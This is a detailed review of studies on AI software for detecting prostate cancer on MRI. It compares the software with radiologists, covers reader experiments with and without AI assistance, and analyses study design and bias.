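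The organisers combined the five best algorithms into one system. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning algorithm came from Guerbet, a French imaging company, and the other four from teams based mainly at universities in Sydney, Hefei, Istanbul and Stanford. All five were trained on the same 9,107 scans from the Dutch centres. Another 100 scans were used for tuning and 1,000 for testing. The Norwegian centre supplied only test scans.

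Each of the five algorithms is a group of neural networks, and the combined system gives all five equal weight. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes, because four low scores dilute one model's false alarm. It also makes the system slow, taking an average of 30.5 minutes per scan on a typical cloud computer. A retrained successor built from a single algorithm needs an estimated four to seven minutes.

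The system reads the biparametric images together with the man's age, PSA level and prostate volume. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies that found a clear benefit from including such clinical details and others that found none. Saha told UroToday that the models rely mostly on the diffusion images and use the T2-weighted ones for some cases, especially in the transition zone, an approach similar to that of PI-RADS. He said that adding the contrast images made little difference in unpublished experiments.

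### Software against 62 radiologists

For the first comparison, the researchers drew 400 of the 1,000 test scans at random. Of the 400 men scanned, 133 had significant cancer. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that 62 radiologists from 45 centres in 20 countries read the scans. The radiologists had one to 23 years of experience with prostate MRI, with a median of seven, according to PI-CAI's *Reader Study*. Forty-six counted as experts, meaning they had read more than 1,000 prostate scans in total and read more than 200 a year.

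Reading all 400 scans would have taken each radiologist too long, so the researchers divided the radiologists and scans into four blocks with similar shares of experienced readers and cancers. Each radiologist read about 100 scans, and about 15 radiologists read each scan. They used a web viewer to assess the biparametric images first, then saw the contrast images as well and could change their answers. They also saw each man's age, PSA level, prostate volume and PSA density. Besides PI-RADS scores, they gave each man a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

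The software had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the radiologists. The confidence interval for the difference had a lower bound of 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The experts' AUC of 0.869 was higher than the other readers' 0.833 but still below the software's, so inexperienced readers did not cause the gap. The radiologists also had contrast images that the software lacked, though these had raised their AUC only from 0.853 to 0.859.

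To put the difference in terms of patients, Saha and colleagues set the software's threshold to match the radiologists at a PI-RADS score of 3 or higher. They matched it once on specificity (57.7%) and once on sensitivity (89.4%). Applied to the 400 men, their percentages give roughly these counts:

| | Significant cancers flagged, of 133 | Other men flagged, of 267 |
|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 119 | 113 |
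| Software, same specificity | 127 or 128 | 113 |
| Software, same sensitivity | 119 | 56 |

At the same sensitivity, the software would also have led to 20% fewer diagnoses of group 1 cancer, about 32 instead of 40. These are large gains, but the researchers could match the thresholds exactly only because they already had the results. A hospital has to choose a threshold before the scans arrive, so its trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms may differ.

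### Software against the original reports

Saha and colleagues also compared the software with the reports that hospital radiologists had written for all 1,000 test scans as part of the men's care. They tested whether the software was non-inferior, meaning worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance, here 5 percentage points. At the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.1%, the software cleared 68.9% of the men without significant cancer and the radiologists cleared 69.0%, a difference of about one man.

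The researchers wrote that non-inferiority was "not confirmed", although the lower end of their confidence interval for the difference was −4 points, inside the margin of −5, which would normally show non-inferiority. Saha told UroToday that the software had failed by a single false positive, whereas *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* cites the same comparison as showing non-inferiority. Either way, the software and the hospital radiologists did about equally well.

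The software beat one group of radiologists and tied with another. Saha's explanation is that the hospital radiologists had the patient's history, could ask a colleague and could discuss the case at a meeting with urologists. The 62 study readers had none of this, and their decisions didn't affect patients.

That is probably part of the answer, but the 400 scans also seem to have been harder than the rest. The software's AUC was 0.91 on the 400 and 0.93 on all 1,000, according to Pawel Rajwa's commentary on Saha and colleagues. It was 0.947 on another 360 of the 1,000, which Twilt and colleagues later used to test assisted reading. At a sensitivity of about 96%, the software cleared 58% of the men without significant cancer among the 400 and 69% among the 1,000. Chance could easily produce that gap, because specificity at such high sensitivity depends on a few difficult cancers (at 96%, only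 five of 133 are missed). Some of the hospital radiologists' apparent advantage over the 62 study readers may therefore come from easier scans.

Verification bias also favours the hospital radiologists over both the software and the 62 study readers, because these radiologists' reports influenced who had a biopsy. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* notes that 59% of the men with negative scans in PI-CAI never had a biopsy. Follow-up lasted a median of five years, which may not have been long enough to reveal every cancer the hospital radiologists missed. The software had also been trained on scans from these hospitals, while most of the study readers had no earlier practice with such scans.

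The PI-CAI results suggest that the software does better than the average radiologist working alone at a screen, and about as well as radiologists at specialist centres with their usual help. The researchers excluded scans of inadequate quality and men previously diagnosed with significant cancer.

### A simulation of triage

*Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* points out that radiologists have just as many scans to read when software only advises them. In *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), the PI-CAI consortium used the 62 radiologists' existing readings to estimate what would happen if some scans bypassed the radiologist.

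The researchers used 100 other scans to set two thresholds. The software alone classifies a man as positive if his score is above the upper threshold and negative if it is below the lower one. A radiologist reads the scans in between. When they applied this rule to the 400 scans, the software classified 195 (49%) on its own. Its sensitivity and specificity on those scans were both 94.7%, so it missed about one in 19 men with significant cancer and wrongly flagged about one in 19 men without it.

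Sensitivity for the whole pathway was 89.0%, compared with 89.4% when radiologists read every scan. Specificity rose from 57.7% to 69.2%, which is about 31 fewer false alarms among 267 men. The 195 scans were those with the most extreme scores and were probably easier for people too, so the 94.7% does not show that the software reads better than a radiologist with a sensitivity of 89.4%.

The improvement in specificity also depends on which radiologists are used for comparison. The 62 readers had no patient history and no colleagues to ask. Hospital radiologists in the larger PI-CAI comparison had a specificity of 69.0% with a sensitivity of 96.1%, although on a different and perhaps easier set of scans. Triage might improve specificity much less at a hospital whose radiologists already perform at that level.

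The radiologists whose readings were used in the simulation had read the uncertain scans mixed in with straightforward ones, without knowing how the software had scored them, so the simulation didn't test how they would perform under the new arrangement. They might flag more or fewer men if they received only difficult scans and knew why. Matthew Cooperberg, the urologist who interviewed Saha for UroToday, also worried that radiologists would lose experience if they saw only the complicated cases.

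Halving the number of scans would not halve the work, since the remaining ones probably take longer to read. Someone may also have to check the software's outline of a suspected cancer before a urologist aims a biopsy needle at it.

### Tests of commercial products

Hospitals can learn little from PI-CAI about the software they can buy. Saha told UroToday that his group had approached companies at two major radiology conferences and that most were unwilling to have their products tested. Siemens Healthineers entered a research prototype, which scored better than the radiologists, and later agreed to have the product it sells tested. Most evidence on commercial software therefore comes from separate studies, often with the manufacturer's involvement.

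Engel, Nedelcu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of a fully automated AI algorithm for lesion detection*, tested a Siemens program on 272 men scanned in Freiburg between 2017 and 2020. At least one author is affiliated with Siemens Healthineers. One network in the program marks suspicious areas on the biparametric images, and a second removes false positives. The program gives each remaining lesion a level of suspicion up to 100 and converts this into a PI-RADS score. A level below 60 becomes a 1 or 2, and 60 to 79 becomes a 3. Anything higher becomes a 4, or a 5 if the lesion measures at least 15 mm.

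The reference standard was unusually thorough. Every man had both targeted and systematic biopsies, with an average of 34 cores. The researchers compared the program with the original reports, which trainees had written under the supervision of radiologists with varying experience.

| | Significant cancers flagged, of 135 | Other men cleared, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, threshold 3 | 133 | 9 |
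| Software, threshold 3 | 127 | 63 |
| Reports, threshold 4 | 129 | 43 |
| Software, threshold 4 | 121 | 79 |

At a threshold of 3, the reports had a specificity of just 6.6%, mostly because everyone in the study had a biopsy. As a result, only 11 of the 272 men had a reported score of 1 or 2, and the researchers could not count the many men whom the same radiologists had correctly judged not to need a biopsy. This verification bias probably also makes the reports' sensitivity of 98.5% too high.

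The study is better evidence on the narrower question of what the software could add once a radiologist has called a scan suspicious. Radiologists flagged 261 men. The software would have correctly cleared 62 of them, but it would also have cleared 8 with significant cancer. Engel and colleagues describe this as missing 3%, which is the share of all 261 flagged men, but it is 6% of the 133 who had cancer. In four of the eight, only the systematic cores had found the significant cancer, and the targeted cores had missed it.

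The program's measured accuracy also depends on how it reports its findings. Its AUC was 0.850 when the researchers used the raw level of suspicion but 0.780 when they converted it to PI-RADS scores, close to the 0.786 for the radiologists' reports. Comparing the raw score with the radiologists' coarser PI-RADS scores would therefore overstate the software's accuracy relative to theirs.

*AI-powered prostate cancer detection* compared Pi, a program from the British company Lucida Medical, with the original readings of MRI scans from 252 men at six British hospitals. Lucida Medical funded the study. As in the larger PI-CAI comparison, expert radiologists had made the original readings with support from a multidisciplinary team. The radiologists had an AUC of 0.95, and Pi had an AUC of 0.91. At a threshold fixed in advance, Pi had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67%, while the radiologists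 had 99% and 73% at a PI-RADS threshold of 3.

The researchers still concluded that Pi was non-inferior, because they had decided to accept an AUC up to 0.10 lower. The confidence interval for the difference went down to −0.078, so Pi would have failed with the 0.05 margin that PI-CAI used. Even non-inferiority with the 0.10 margin is somewhat doubtful, because the reported p-value was 0.044 and the researchers had set a significance level of 0.025.

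Verification bias probably exaggerates the radiologists' lead, because 115 of the 252 men were counted as clear without a biopsy, and the radiologists had scored all 115 as 1 or 2. Pi was also less reliable at locating the cancer, marking 83 of 96 significant lesions compared with 89 for the radiologists.

Tests of other programs gave similar results. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports that a program called ProAI had an AUC of 0.93 on scans from outside hospitals, comparable to PI-RADS. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, licensed software and routine readings also had similar AUCs, in an unusual group of men, 86.5% of whom had significant cancer.

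### What stand-alone accuracy means for a radiologist

These studies can show whether a program extracts information that a radiologist might use. To be useful as a second reader, the program must be accurate and also make different mistakes from the radiologist. In the Freiburg study, at a PI-RADS threshold of 3, the radiologists' reports missed two men with significant cancer and the software missed eight, but none of these men were missed by both. The PI-RADS scores from the reports and the software agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.38.

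It is harder to know what a radiologist should do when she and the software disagree. If the Freiburg radiologists had accepted every "clear" result from the software, they would have spared 62 men a needless biopsy but missed eight cancers. Ignoring the software would have gained them nothing. To do better than either, they would have had to recognise which of those 70 results were correct. A comparison of separate readings cannot show whether radiologists can do this, because none of them saw the software's results.

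Consistency is also hard to judge from stand-alone accuracy. A fixed program normally gives the same result for the same images, whereas the radiologists in the study by Smith and colleagues changed their scores for about three lesions in ten. But a second scan of the same man produces slightly different images, which the program may score differently. Two radiologists can also respond differently to the same output.

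The program's performance can vary between hospitals too. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, Pi used the same threshold everywhere, yet it flagged 17% of the men without significant cancer at one hospital and 77% at another. With only 42 men from each hospital, these figures are rough, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. At a third hospital, Pi's sensitivity was only 82%. The researchers suggest adjusting the threshold for the hospitals where Pi did worse. The same score could then lead to a biopsy at one hospital and not at another.

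## Reader experiments that measured accuracy with and without AI

Researchers test whether radiologists can make good use of a program's output by asking them to score the same scans with and without it, then comparing both sets of scores with the biopsy and follow-up results. Statisticians call this a multireader multicase study. The study by Twilt and colleagues had 61 readers, far more than most, from 53 centres in 17 countries. They had a median of five years' experience with prostate MRI, and 18 were still in training. Between March and July 2024 they read scans online, with and without the combined PI-CAI system.

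### How the crossover design works

Readers who score all the scans first without software and then with it might do better the second time simply because they have practised or remember some cases. A crossover design deals with this by including both conditions in each session.

Twilt and colleagues randomly divided the readers and scans into six groups, balancing them for hospital, cancer rate and reader experience. Each group had 60 scans and 8 to 11 readers. In the first session, readers scored 30 of their 60 scans with the software and 30 without, in four alternating blocks. After a four-week wash-out period, they scored all 60 again in a new order, using the software only for the scans they had first scored without it.

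Readers saw the biparametric images and each man's age, PSA level, prostate volume and PSA density, both with and without AI. They marked any lesion they scored 3 or higher and gave each man an overall suspicion score. Before starting, they received a guide to the software and practised on six example scans.

Swapping the conditions cancels out any general improvement between the sessions, because each condition comes second for half the scans. But a reader who saw the software mark a spot in the first session might still recognise it a month later when reading without help, which would make the software seem less useful than it is. A four-week wash-out period makes this less likely, but may not be long enough for the most memorable scans.

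### Why readers and scans both count as samples

Twilt and colleagues used the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which allows for the possibility that the readers in the study happened to benefit from the software more than most radiologists would, or that the scans happened to suit it. This matters to a hospital considering the software because its own radiologists and patients were not in the study.

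When J readers all score the same scans, the variance of their average gain from the software is

Var = [v + (J − 1) × c] / J

Here v is the variance of one reader's gain, and c is the covariance between the gains of two readers who score the same scans. The covariance is usually positive because a set of scans that suits the software raises every reader's gain. The method estimates v and c from the study's scores.

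Suppose v is 16 and c is 4, in squared percentage points. With four readers, the variance is (16 + 12) / 4 = 7, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points. With 16 readers, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, but adding readers can never bring it below 2.0, the square root of c. Reducing it further requires more scans. This is a good reason to divide the scans among groups of readers, as Twilt and colleagues did. Their readers covered 360 scans in total, but none had to read more than 60.

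The 3,660 pairs of scores came from only 61 readers and 360 men, so an analysis that treated each pair as if it came from a different patient would give confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

### What the software added for 61 readers

With the software, the readers' average AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916. The confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.018 to 0.049. At a PI-RADS threshold of 3, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. All three gains were statistically significant after a correction for testing three outcomes. Of the 360 men, 122 (34%) had significant cancer, so the percentages give these counts for an average reader:

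| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Significant cancers flagged, of 122 | 115 | 118 |
| Significant cancers missed | 7 | 4 |
| Other men flagged, of 238 | 127 | 119 |

The software therefore helped the average reader find about three more cancers. Twilt and colleagues also report 10 fewer false alarms, although their percentages work out to about eight. The confidence intervals range from one to five more cancers and from two to 14 fewer false alarms.

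Missing four cancers instead of seven is a worthwhile improvement. The reduction in false alarms is less impressive, since an assisted reader still flagged half of the men without significant cancer. The software also did not reduce the number of group 1 cancers that readers would have sent to biopsy, which averaged 35 with and without it.

Readers with less experience seemed to gain more from AI. Twilt and colleagues classed 34 readers as experts, using PI-CAI's definition. With AI, the experts' AUC rose by 0.018 and the other readers' by 0.053. Across the 360 men, an expert found about two more cancers and raised seven fewer false alarms, while a non-expert found four or five more cancers and raised 10 fewer false alarms. The researchers treated this comparison as exploratory, and the confidence intervals for the two AUC gains overlap slightly.

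Non-experts using the software had a higher AUC than experts without it, and higher sensitivity than experts with or without it. But their specificity was still lower than that of unassisted experts, so a hospital could not expect the software to make trainees as good as experts at avoiding needless biopsies.

The software alone had an AUC of 0.947. Using it closed only about half the gap between the readers' unassisted AUC and the software's, so they must have overruled it on some scans where it was right.

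The improvement did not depend on the choice of threshold. Sensitivity and specificity also rose when the researchers counted only scores of 4 and 5 as positive, and when they also counted a score of 3 in men with a PSA density of at least 0.15.

### How many scores changed, and why

The small average gain came from many changes in both directions. Readers gave a different score with the software in 1,195 of the 3,660 pairs (33%), going higher in 566 and lower in 629. In 608 pairs (17%), the change crossed the threshold of 3, which could have altered the decision about a biopsy. The score was positive only with the software in 278 of these pairs and only without it in 330. At least one reader switched between positive and negative for 246 of the 360 men.

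These counts and the accuracy figures together show roughly how many switches were improvements. An average reader scoring all 360 men would have switched on about 60 of them, and would have been right about 11 more men with the software than without it (three more cancers found and eight fewer false alarms). That requires about 36 switches from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, so many individual patients could have received a worse reading even though the software helped overall.

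But ordinary inconsistency, rather than the software, probably accounts for a large share of these changes. The radiologists whom Smith and colleagues tested changed about 30% of their scores without any software, only slightly less than the 33% here. The comparison is rough, because those radiologists reread only suspicious lesions, and readers are more consistent about scans that look healthy.

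A repeat unassisted reading would have measured that share. If it had shown that an average reader switches on 36 of the 360 men anyway, about 18 of those switches would be improvements and 18 would be mistakes, because two unassisted readings should be equally accurate on average. That would leave 24 extra switches with the software, of which about 18 would be improvements and six would be mistakes. If readers switched less often on their own, the software would account for more of the mistakes. Without the repeat reading, it is unknown how often the software caused mistakes.

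This uncertainty does not undermine the average gain, because readers are inconsistent both with and without the software. The software also clearly influenced their scores, which shifted toward its own in a way that random variation would not explain. When it gave a scan a low score, readers chose a PI-RADS score of 1 or 2 more often than they had without it, and when it gave a high score, they chose 4 or 5 more often.

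On scans that the software gave an uncertain score of 6 out of 10, readers chose the equivocal PI-RADS score of 3 more often with its help (29% of readings) than without it (24%). Overall, the software did not reduce the number of 3s. Among men with a PI-RADS score of 1 or 2, the share with significant cancer was 6% without the software and 3% with it, which made a low score more reassuring.

The study's main text gives no kappa between readers in either condition, so it does not show whether the software made them agree more. The counts of changed scores do not show this either, because they compare each reader's own scores with and without the software.

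### Limits of the largest experiment

Twilt and colleagues tested the software on patients for whom it was likely to work well. Of the 360 scans, 286 came from the three Dutch centres that had supplied its training data, though the test scans were not used in training. The other 74 came from Trondheim in Norway. Those 74 would have been the better test, but the main text does not report separately how much readers gained on them. Siemens scanners produced 301 of the scans, and the 59 from Philips scanners all came from one Dutch centre. Readers elsewhere could gain less if the software makes more mistakes on their patients.

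The readers also worked on an unfamiliar online workstation, which may have affected their accuracy more than the software did. The hospital radiologists who originally reported the same 360 scans gave 189 men a score of 3 or higher. If those radiologists found 115 of the cancers, as the unassisted study readers did on average, they raised about 74 false alarms. The study readers raised 127 without the software and 119 with it.

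The hospital radiologists had contrast images, and verification bias favoured them, as it did in PI-CAI. Even so, the difference is much larger than the eight false alarms that the software removed. The software might help less when radiologists already perform at that level, or it might correct different mistakes. We can't determine which from an experiment at an online workstation.

Twilt and colleagues did not measure reading time, so their study also does not show whether radiologists, who were more accurate with AI, were faster or slower with it.

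### Experiments that found larger gains

Earlier experiments had suggested that software helps inexperienced readers most. *The Present and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Urological Cancer*, a review, describes two of them. In a study by Labus and colleagues, less experienced readers reached an AUC of 0.80 with software, close to the experts' 0.84. In the other, by Winkel and colleagues, readers' accuracy rose from 84% to 88%.

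The gain in specificity was much larger in a Chinese experiment. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 16 radiologists read 480 scans from three hospitals. The radiologists had one to five years' experience with prostate MRI, and half had read fewer than 50 prostate scans. The experiment was again a crossover with a four-week wash-out period. The software outlined and measured the prostate and any suspicious lesions, then entered its findings in the report. The radiologist could accept, change or reject them.

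With this help, the radiologists flagged 168 of the 180 men with significant cancer instead of 159. Sensitivity rose from 88.3% to 93.9%, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). They also flagged 86 of the 300 men without significant cancer instead of 126, and specificity rose from 57.7% to 71.7%. The median time to read and report a scan fell from 423 seconds to 185. Much of that reduction could have come from the software making routine measurements, rather than from faster decisions about cancer.

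Sun and colleagues had each scan read by only one radiologist, so each radiologist read 30 scans in each condition. They compared the totals with a chi-square test, which ignores who read each scan. If a few of the 16 radiologists were unusually poor without the software, they could account for much of the gain, and the test would not detect this. Two of the researchers worked for a medical technology company in Beijing.

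The choice of scans also favoured the software. Sun and colleagues left out cancers that were invisible on MRI, scans that seemed to show cancer but had a benign biopsy, and obvious advanced cancers, since radiologists can find those unaided. Software helps little with any of these scans. For example, if it helps with 20 scans in 100 and researchers remove 40 of the others, it will seem to help with one scan in three instead of one in five.

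Their definition of significant cancer was also broader than usual, because it included Gleason 6 tumours of at least half a millilitre, which ordinarily count as group 1.

Two of the same researchers, Sun and Wang, later used data from 900 patients at two centres. In *Assessing the performance of AI assistance for prostate MRI*, they report that radiologists were more accurate and more confident with AI, particularly those with less experience, but their synopsis gives no figures for either improvement.

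### Counting lesions instead of patients

Zhaoyu Xing and colleagues reported some of the largest gains, using software from the Chinese company United Imaging Intelligence. Ten readers, with an average of three years' experience, each read all 407 scans with and without the software. They found 67.3% of the cancerous lesions without it and 85.5% with it, according to *Adjunctive AI Provides Over 18 Percent Higher Lesion-Level Sensitivity on Prostate MRI* (Hall, 2025). Specificity rose from 75.9% to 79.5%.

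Most of the extra lesions were small. With AI, sensitivity rose from 38.3% to 74.3% for lesions under 1 cm across and from 90.4% to 97% for those over 3 cm, which readers can usually see without much help. But a man with one large tumour and one small one will probably have a biopsy even if the radiologist overlooks the small one. Radiology Business' *AI ups detection of small prostate lesions by nearly 20%* reports that sensitivity per patient rose by only about 4%.

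The extra lesions could still matter, because they might show a urologist where to aim the needle and because the smaller tumour is occasionally the more dangerous one. They would make much less difference to the decision whether to do a biopsy.

Xing and colleagues also measured accuracy using the area under the alternative free-response curve, which takes location into account. It is roughly the chance that a reader gives a correctly located cancer a higher score than the most suspicious false mark on a healthy man's scan. The area was 0.761 for readers alone, 0.831 for the software alone and 0.869 for readers with the software. These values are not comparable with an ordinary AUC, which ignores location. Readers with the software were more accurate than the software alone, the opposite of what Twilt and colleagues found.

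The readers again worked online. They had no clinical information, and more than 90% of the scans came from one manufacturer's scanners.

A study presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also found a large gain. Yesil (2026), in *Prostate AI Boosts Cancer Detection by 16%*, reports that 12 radiologists read 247 scans and that software raised their sensitivity by an average of 15.8%. All 12 improved, by between 4.6% and 33.6%. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Starting from 60%, for example, average sensitivity would rise to about 76% if they are percentage points, or about 69% if they are relative. Yesil gives no figure for specificity, and warns that greater sensitivity may lead radiologists to flag more harmless lesions.

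The software company DeepHealth has published an abstract, *Impact of an integrated AI platform on prostate MRI interpretation*, about a very similar experiment, possibly the same one. Twelve board-certified radiologists read 250 scans twice, with a four-week wash-out period between readings. The experiment counted any cancer with a Gleason score of 6 or higher, which includes group 1, so sensitivity can rise because readers find more cancers that would be better left alone.

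### Experiments that found no gain, or a trade-off

Some experiments found little or no benefit. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* tested a commercial program with six readers, from residents to experts, and 100 men, 26 of whom had significant cancer. The AUC was 0.86 without the software and 0.87 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sensitivity fell slightly and specificity stayed at 73%. Another experiment, described in *Does deep learning improve the consistency and performance of radiologists* on the European Society of Radiology's website, also found no significant improvement in detecting significant cancer.

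In *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI*, readers scored scans from 127 men, 53 of whom had significant cancer. When readers used the AI software, the average number of missed cancers rose from 5.2 to 8.2, while false alarms fell from about 30 to 24. Less experienced readers' specificity rose from 54% to 67%, but their sensitivity fell from 91% to 83%. The experts' figures changed much less.

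The software in that study may mainly have made readers stricter, and they could have become stricter without it by raising their threshold from 3 to 4. In the earlier table of 100 men, raising the threshold leads to three more missed cancers and 12 fewer needless biopsies. With the software, readers also missed about three more cancers but avoided only six needless biopsies. The groups of men differ too much for an exact comparison, but fewer false alarms are not evidence of better reading if readers also miss more cancers.

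### Why the size of the gain varies so much

The table shows average sensitivity and specificity without and with software in five of these experiments.

| Study | Scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twilt and colleagues | 360 | 94.3% to 96.8% | 46.7% to 50.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 480 | 88.3% to 93.9% | 57.7% to 71.7% |
| Xing and colleagues, reported by Hall | 407 | 67.3% to 85.5% (lesions) | 75.9% to 79.5% |
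| *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI* | 127 | 90.2% to 84.5% | 59.7% to 67.8% |
| *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* | 100 | 89% to 87% | 73% to 73% |

Twilt and colleagues note that smaller studies had mostly found larger gains than theirs. They suggest this may be because they used several hospitals and a large, varied group of readers. That may be part of the explanation, but Sun and colleagues found a large gain and also used several hospitals, with 11 models of scanner.

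Chance is another explanation, especially if researchers and journals prefer positive results. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* shows how imprecise a small study can be. Its three readers scored scans from 105 men, and their AUC for significant cancer was 0.03 higher with software and the short biparametric scan than with the full multiparametric scan. The confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.08, which implies a standard error of about 0.028.

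Suppose the true gain from software is 0.033, as Twilt and colleagues estimated, and many groups run studies with a standard error of about 0.028. Only gains of at least 0.055 would be statistically significant, and about one study in five would observe a gain that large. The significant results would average about 0.07, twice the true gain. Anyone who saw only those results would conclude that small studies find large benefits. The small studies that found no gain, or a loss of sensitivity, suggest that the full set of results is more scattered than the significant results alone.

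Chance cannot explain the result of Xing and colleagues, though, because their 10 readers produced 4,070 pairs of readings, more than the 61 readers in the study by Twilt and colleagues produced. The way Xing and colleagues counted explains much more. When they counted whole patients, sensitivity rose by about 4% and specificity by 3.6 points. The non-experts in the study by Twilt and colleagues gained 3.7 points in sensitivity and 4.3 in specificity. Two very different experiments therefore found nearly the same per-patient benefit for inexperienced readers.

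Readers' experience probably accounts for some of the remaining variation. *AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis using biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1* had two experienced and two novice readers score the scans of 646 men. With AI, their average sensitivity for significant cancer rose from 76% to 82% and their specificity from 47% to 57%, but the experienced readers' gain in sensitivity was not statistically significant. A study with mostly novices will find a larger average gain than one with mostly experts, even if the software is no better.

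Readers also have more to gain from AI when researchers withhold information that radiologists normally use. Readers in the studies by Sun and colleagues and by Xing and colleagues did not know the men's PSA levels, but those in the study by Twilt and colleagues did. A radiologist who knows that a man has a low PSA density may dismiss a doubtful spot without help from software. Without that information, she is more likely to flag it, and the software can then correct a mistake she might not have made in the clinic.

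Patient selection can also inflate gains, and in many published studies it is hard to judge whether it did. Ciccone, Garofano and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 23 studies of software for detecting prostate cancer, including some that tested the software without a radiologist. They rated only about half as having a low risk of bias from patient selection. For 96% of the studies, they had concerns or too little information about whether the patients resembled those seen in practice.

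## Reader experiments that measured agreement with and without AI

Software might make radiologists more consistent even if it does little for their accuracy, because every reader sees the same marks on the same scan. Researchers have tested consistency less often than accuracy, and two recent experiments conflict. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Prostate Biparametric MRI Interpretation*, Gelikman, Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2025) found that six radiologists agreed with each other far more when they used software, although they were no better at telling which men had cancer. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, software did not increase agreement among six other readers.

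### Six radiologists who agreed much more

In a study by Gelikman and colleagues, six radiologists of varying experience read biparametric scans of 180 men in alternating sessions, with and without a program from the US National Cancer Institute. Yee's *AI improves diagnostic consistency in bpMRI for prostate imaging* shows an example of the program's output laid over a T2-weighted image, with the prostate outlined in blue and the suspected cancer in red.

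The researchers used a balanced incomplete block design, in which each reader scores only some of the scans but every pair of readers has the same number in common. With six readers and 180 scans, for example, three readers could score each scan. Each of the 20 possible trios would score nine scans, so each reader would score 90 and each pair would share 36. This halves the reading and still gives every pair equal weight, so two readers who tend to agree cannot dominate the average. However, each pair would be compared on only 36 scans instead of 180.

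For 120 of the men, the reference standard was the removed prostate, which pathologists examined whole. The other 60 were controls with a negative 12-core systematic biopsy. Examining the whole gland reveals tumours too small or too faint to see on MRI, so the radiologists' sensitivity for individual lesions looks low even without software. Hall (2025) reports in *Adjunctive AI Bolsters Lesion-Level PPVs for csPCa in International bpMRI Study* that the researchers acknowledged the biopsy may have missed cancers in some controls.

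| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for lesion scores | 0.336 | 0.748 |
| Kappa for patient scores | 0.507 | 0.704 |
| Marked lesions that were significant cancer | 67.2% | 77.2% |
| Significant cancers that readers marked | 48.0% | 44.4% |
| AUC for patients | 0.832 | 0.822 |

Both rises in kappa are much too large to be due to chance. The fall in sensitivity is small but statistically significant (p = 0.01), while the difference in AUC could easily be due to chance.

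For every 100 significant cancers, the radiologists marked 48 without the software, along with about 23 spots that were not significant cancer. With the software, they marked 44 cancers and about 13 other spots. They made about a fifth fewer marks with the software, and most of the dropped marks were false alarms.

Marking fewer spots could by itself explain part of the rise in agreement. Greer and colleagues found that readers disagree mostly about small or doubtful spots. If the software leads all readers to leave the doubtful spots unmarked, the spots they still mark are the ones they agree on anyway.

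The software improved agreement on lesion size much less. Gelikman and colleagues report that the coverage probability, the chance that two readers' measurements of a lesion fall within a set distance of each other, rose only from 0.367 to 0.397. The readers evidently didn't just copy the measurements from the software's outline, and they could still disagree about whether a lesion reached the 15 mm that separates a score of 4 from a score of 5.

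### Six readers who rarely changed their minds

*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, an experiment by researchers in Naples, tested two experts, two less experienced radiologists and two residents. They scored each multiparametric scan without help, then immediately saw the output of a Siemens program and could revise the score. They knew each man's age, PSA level and PSA density.

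Agreement (kappa) was 0.584 before the readers saw the AI output and 0.573 afterwards. The confidence intervals are narrow enough to rule out a rise as large as the one Gelikman and colleagues found. Agreement on a PI-RADS score of 3, where readers most need help, fell from 0.186 to 0.133.

Kappa could hardly have changed much, because the readers revised only 35 of their 600 scores. The residents made 19 of the revisions, the middle group nine and the experts seven. Six readers form 15 pairs on each scan, and revising one reader's score affects five of those pairs. Even if every revision had made a reader agree with all five colleagues, average agreement between pairs would have risen by less than 12 percentage points.

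The changes were also about as likely to be wrong as right, with 11 moving the score towards the biopsy or follow-up result and 12 moving it away. Readers lowered a suspicious score in 15 readings, and in five of these the man had significant cancer. They raised a score of 2 in eight readings, and the man had significant cancer in only one of these.

The software raised the residents' estimates of the likelihood of significant cancer, given on a scale from 0 to 100, by about 9%, but this seldom led them to change the PI-RADS score they had just chosen. Agreement among all six readers on the 0 to 100 scale rose slightly, from an intraclass correlation of 0.756 to 0.779.

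### Results from other experiments

A 2023 experiment with four radiologists and 153 men had a similar design and found even less change in agreement. The readers scored each biparametric scan, saw the output of a Siemens program and then decided whether to change their scores. They changed six of the 612 scores. Agreement (kappa) was 0.39 without the software and 0.40 with it. The program's AUC was 0.756, below those of all four readers (0.78 to 0.92), so they may have been right to rarely follow it.

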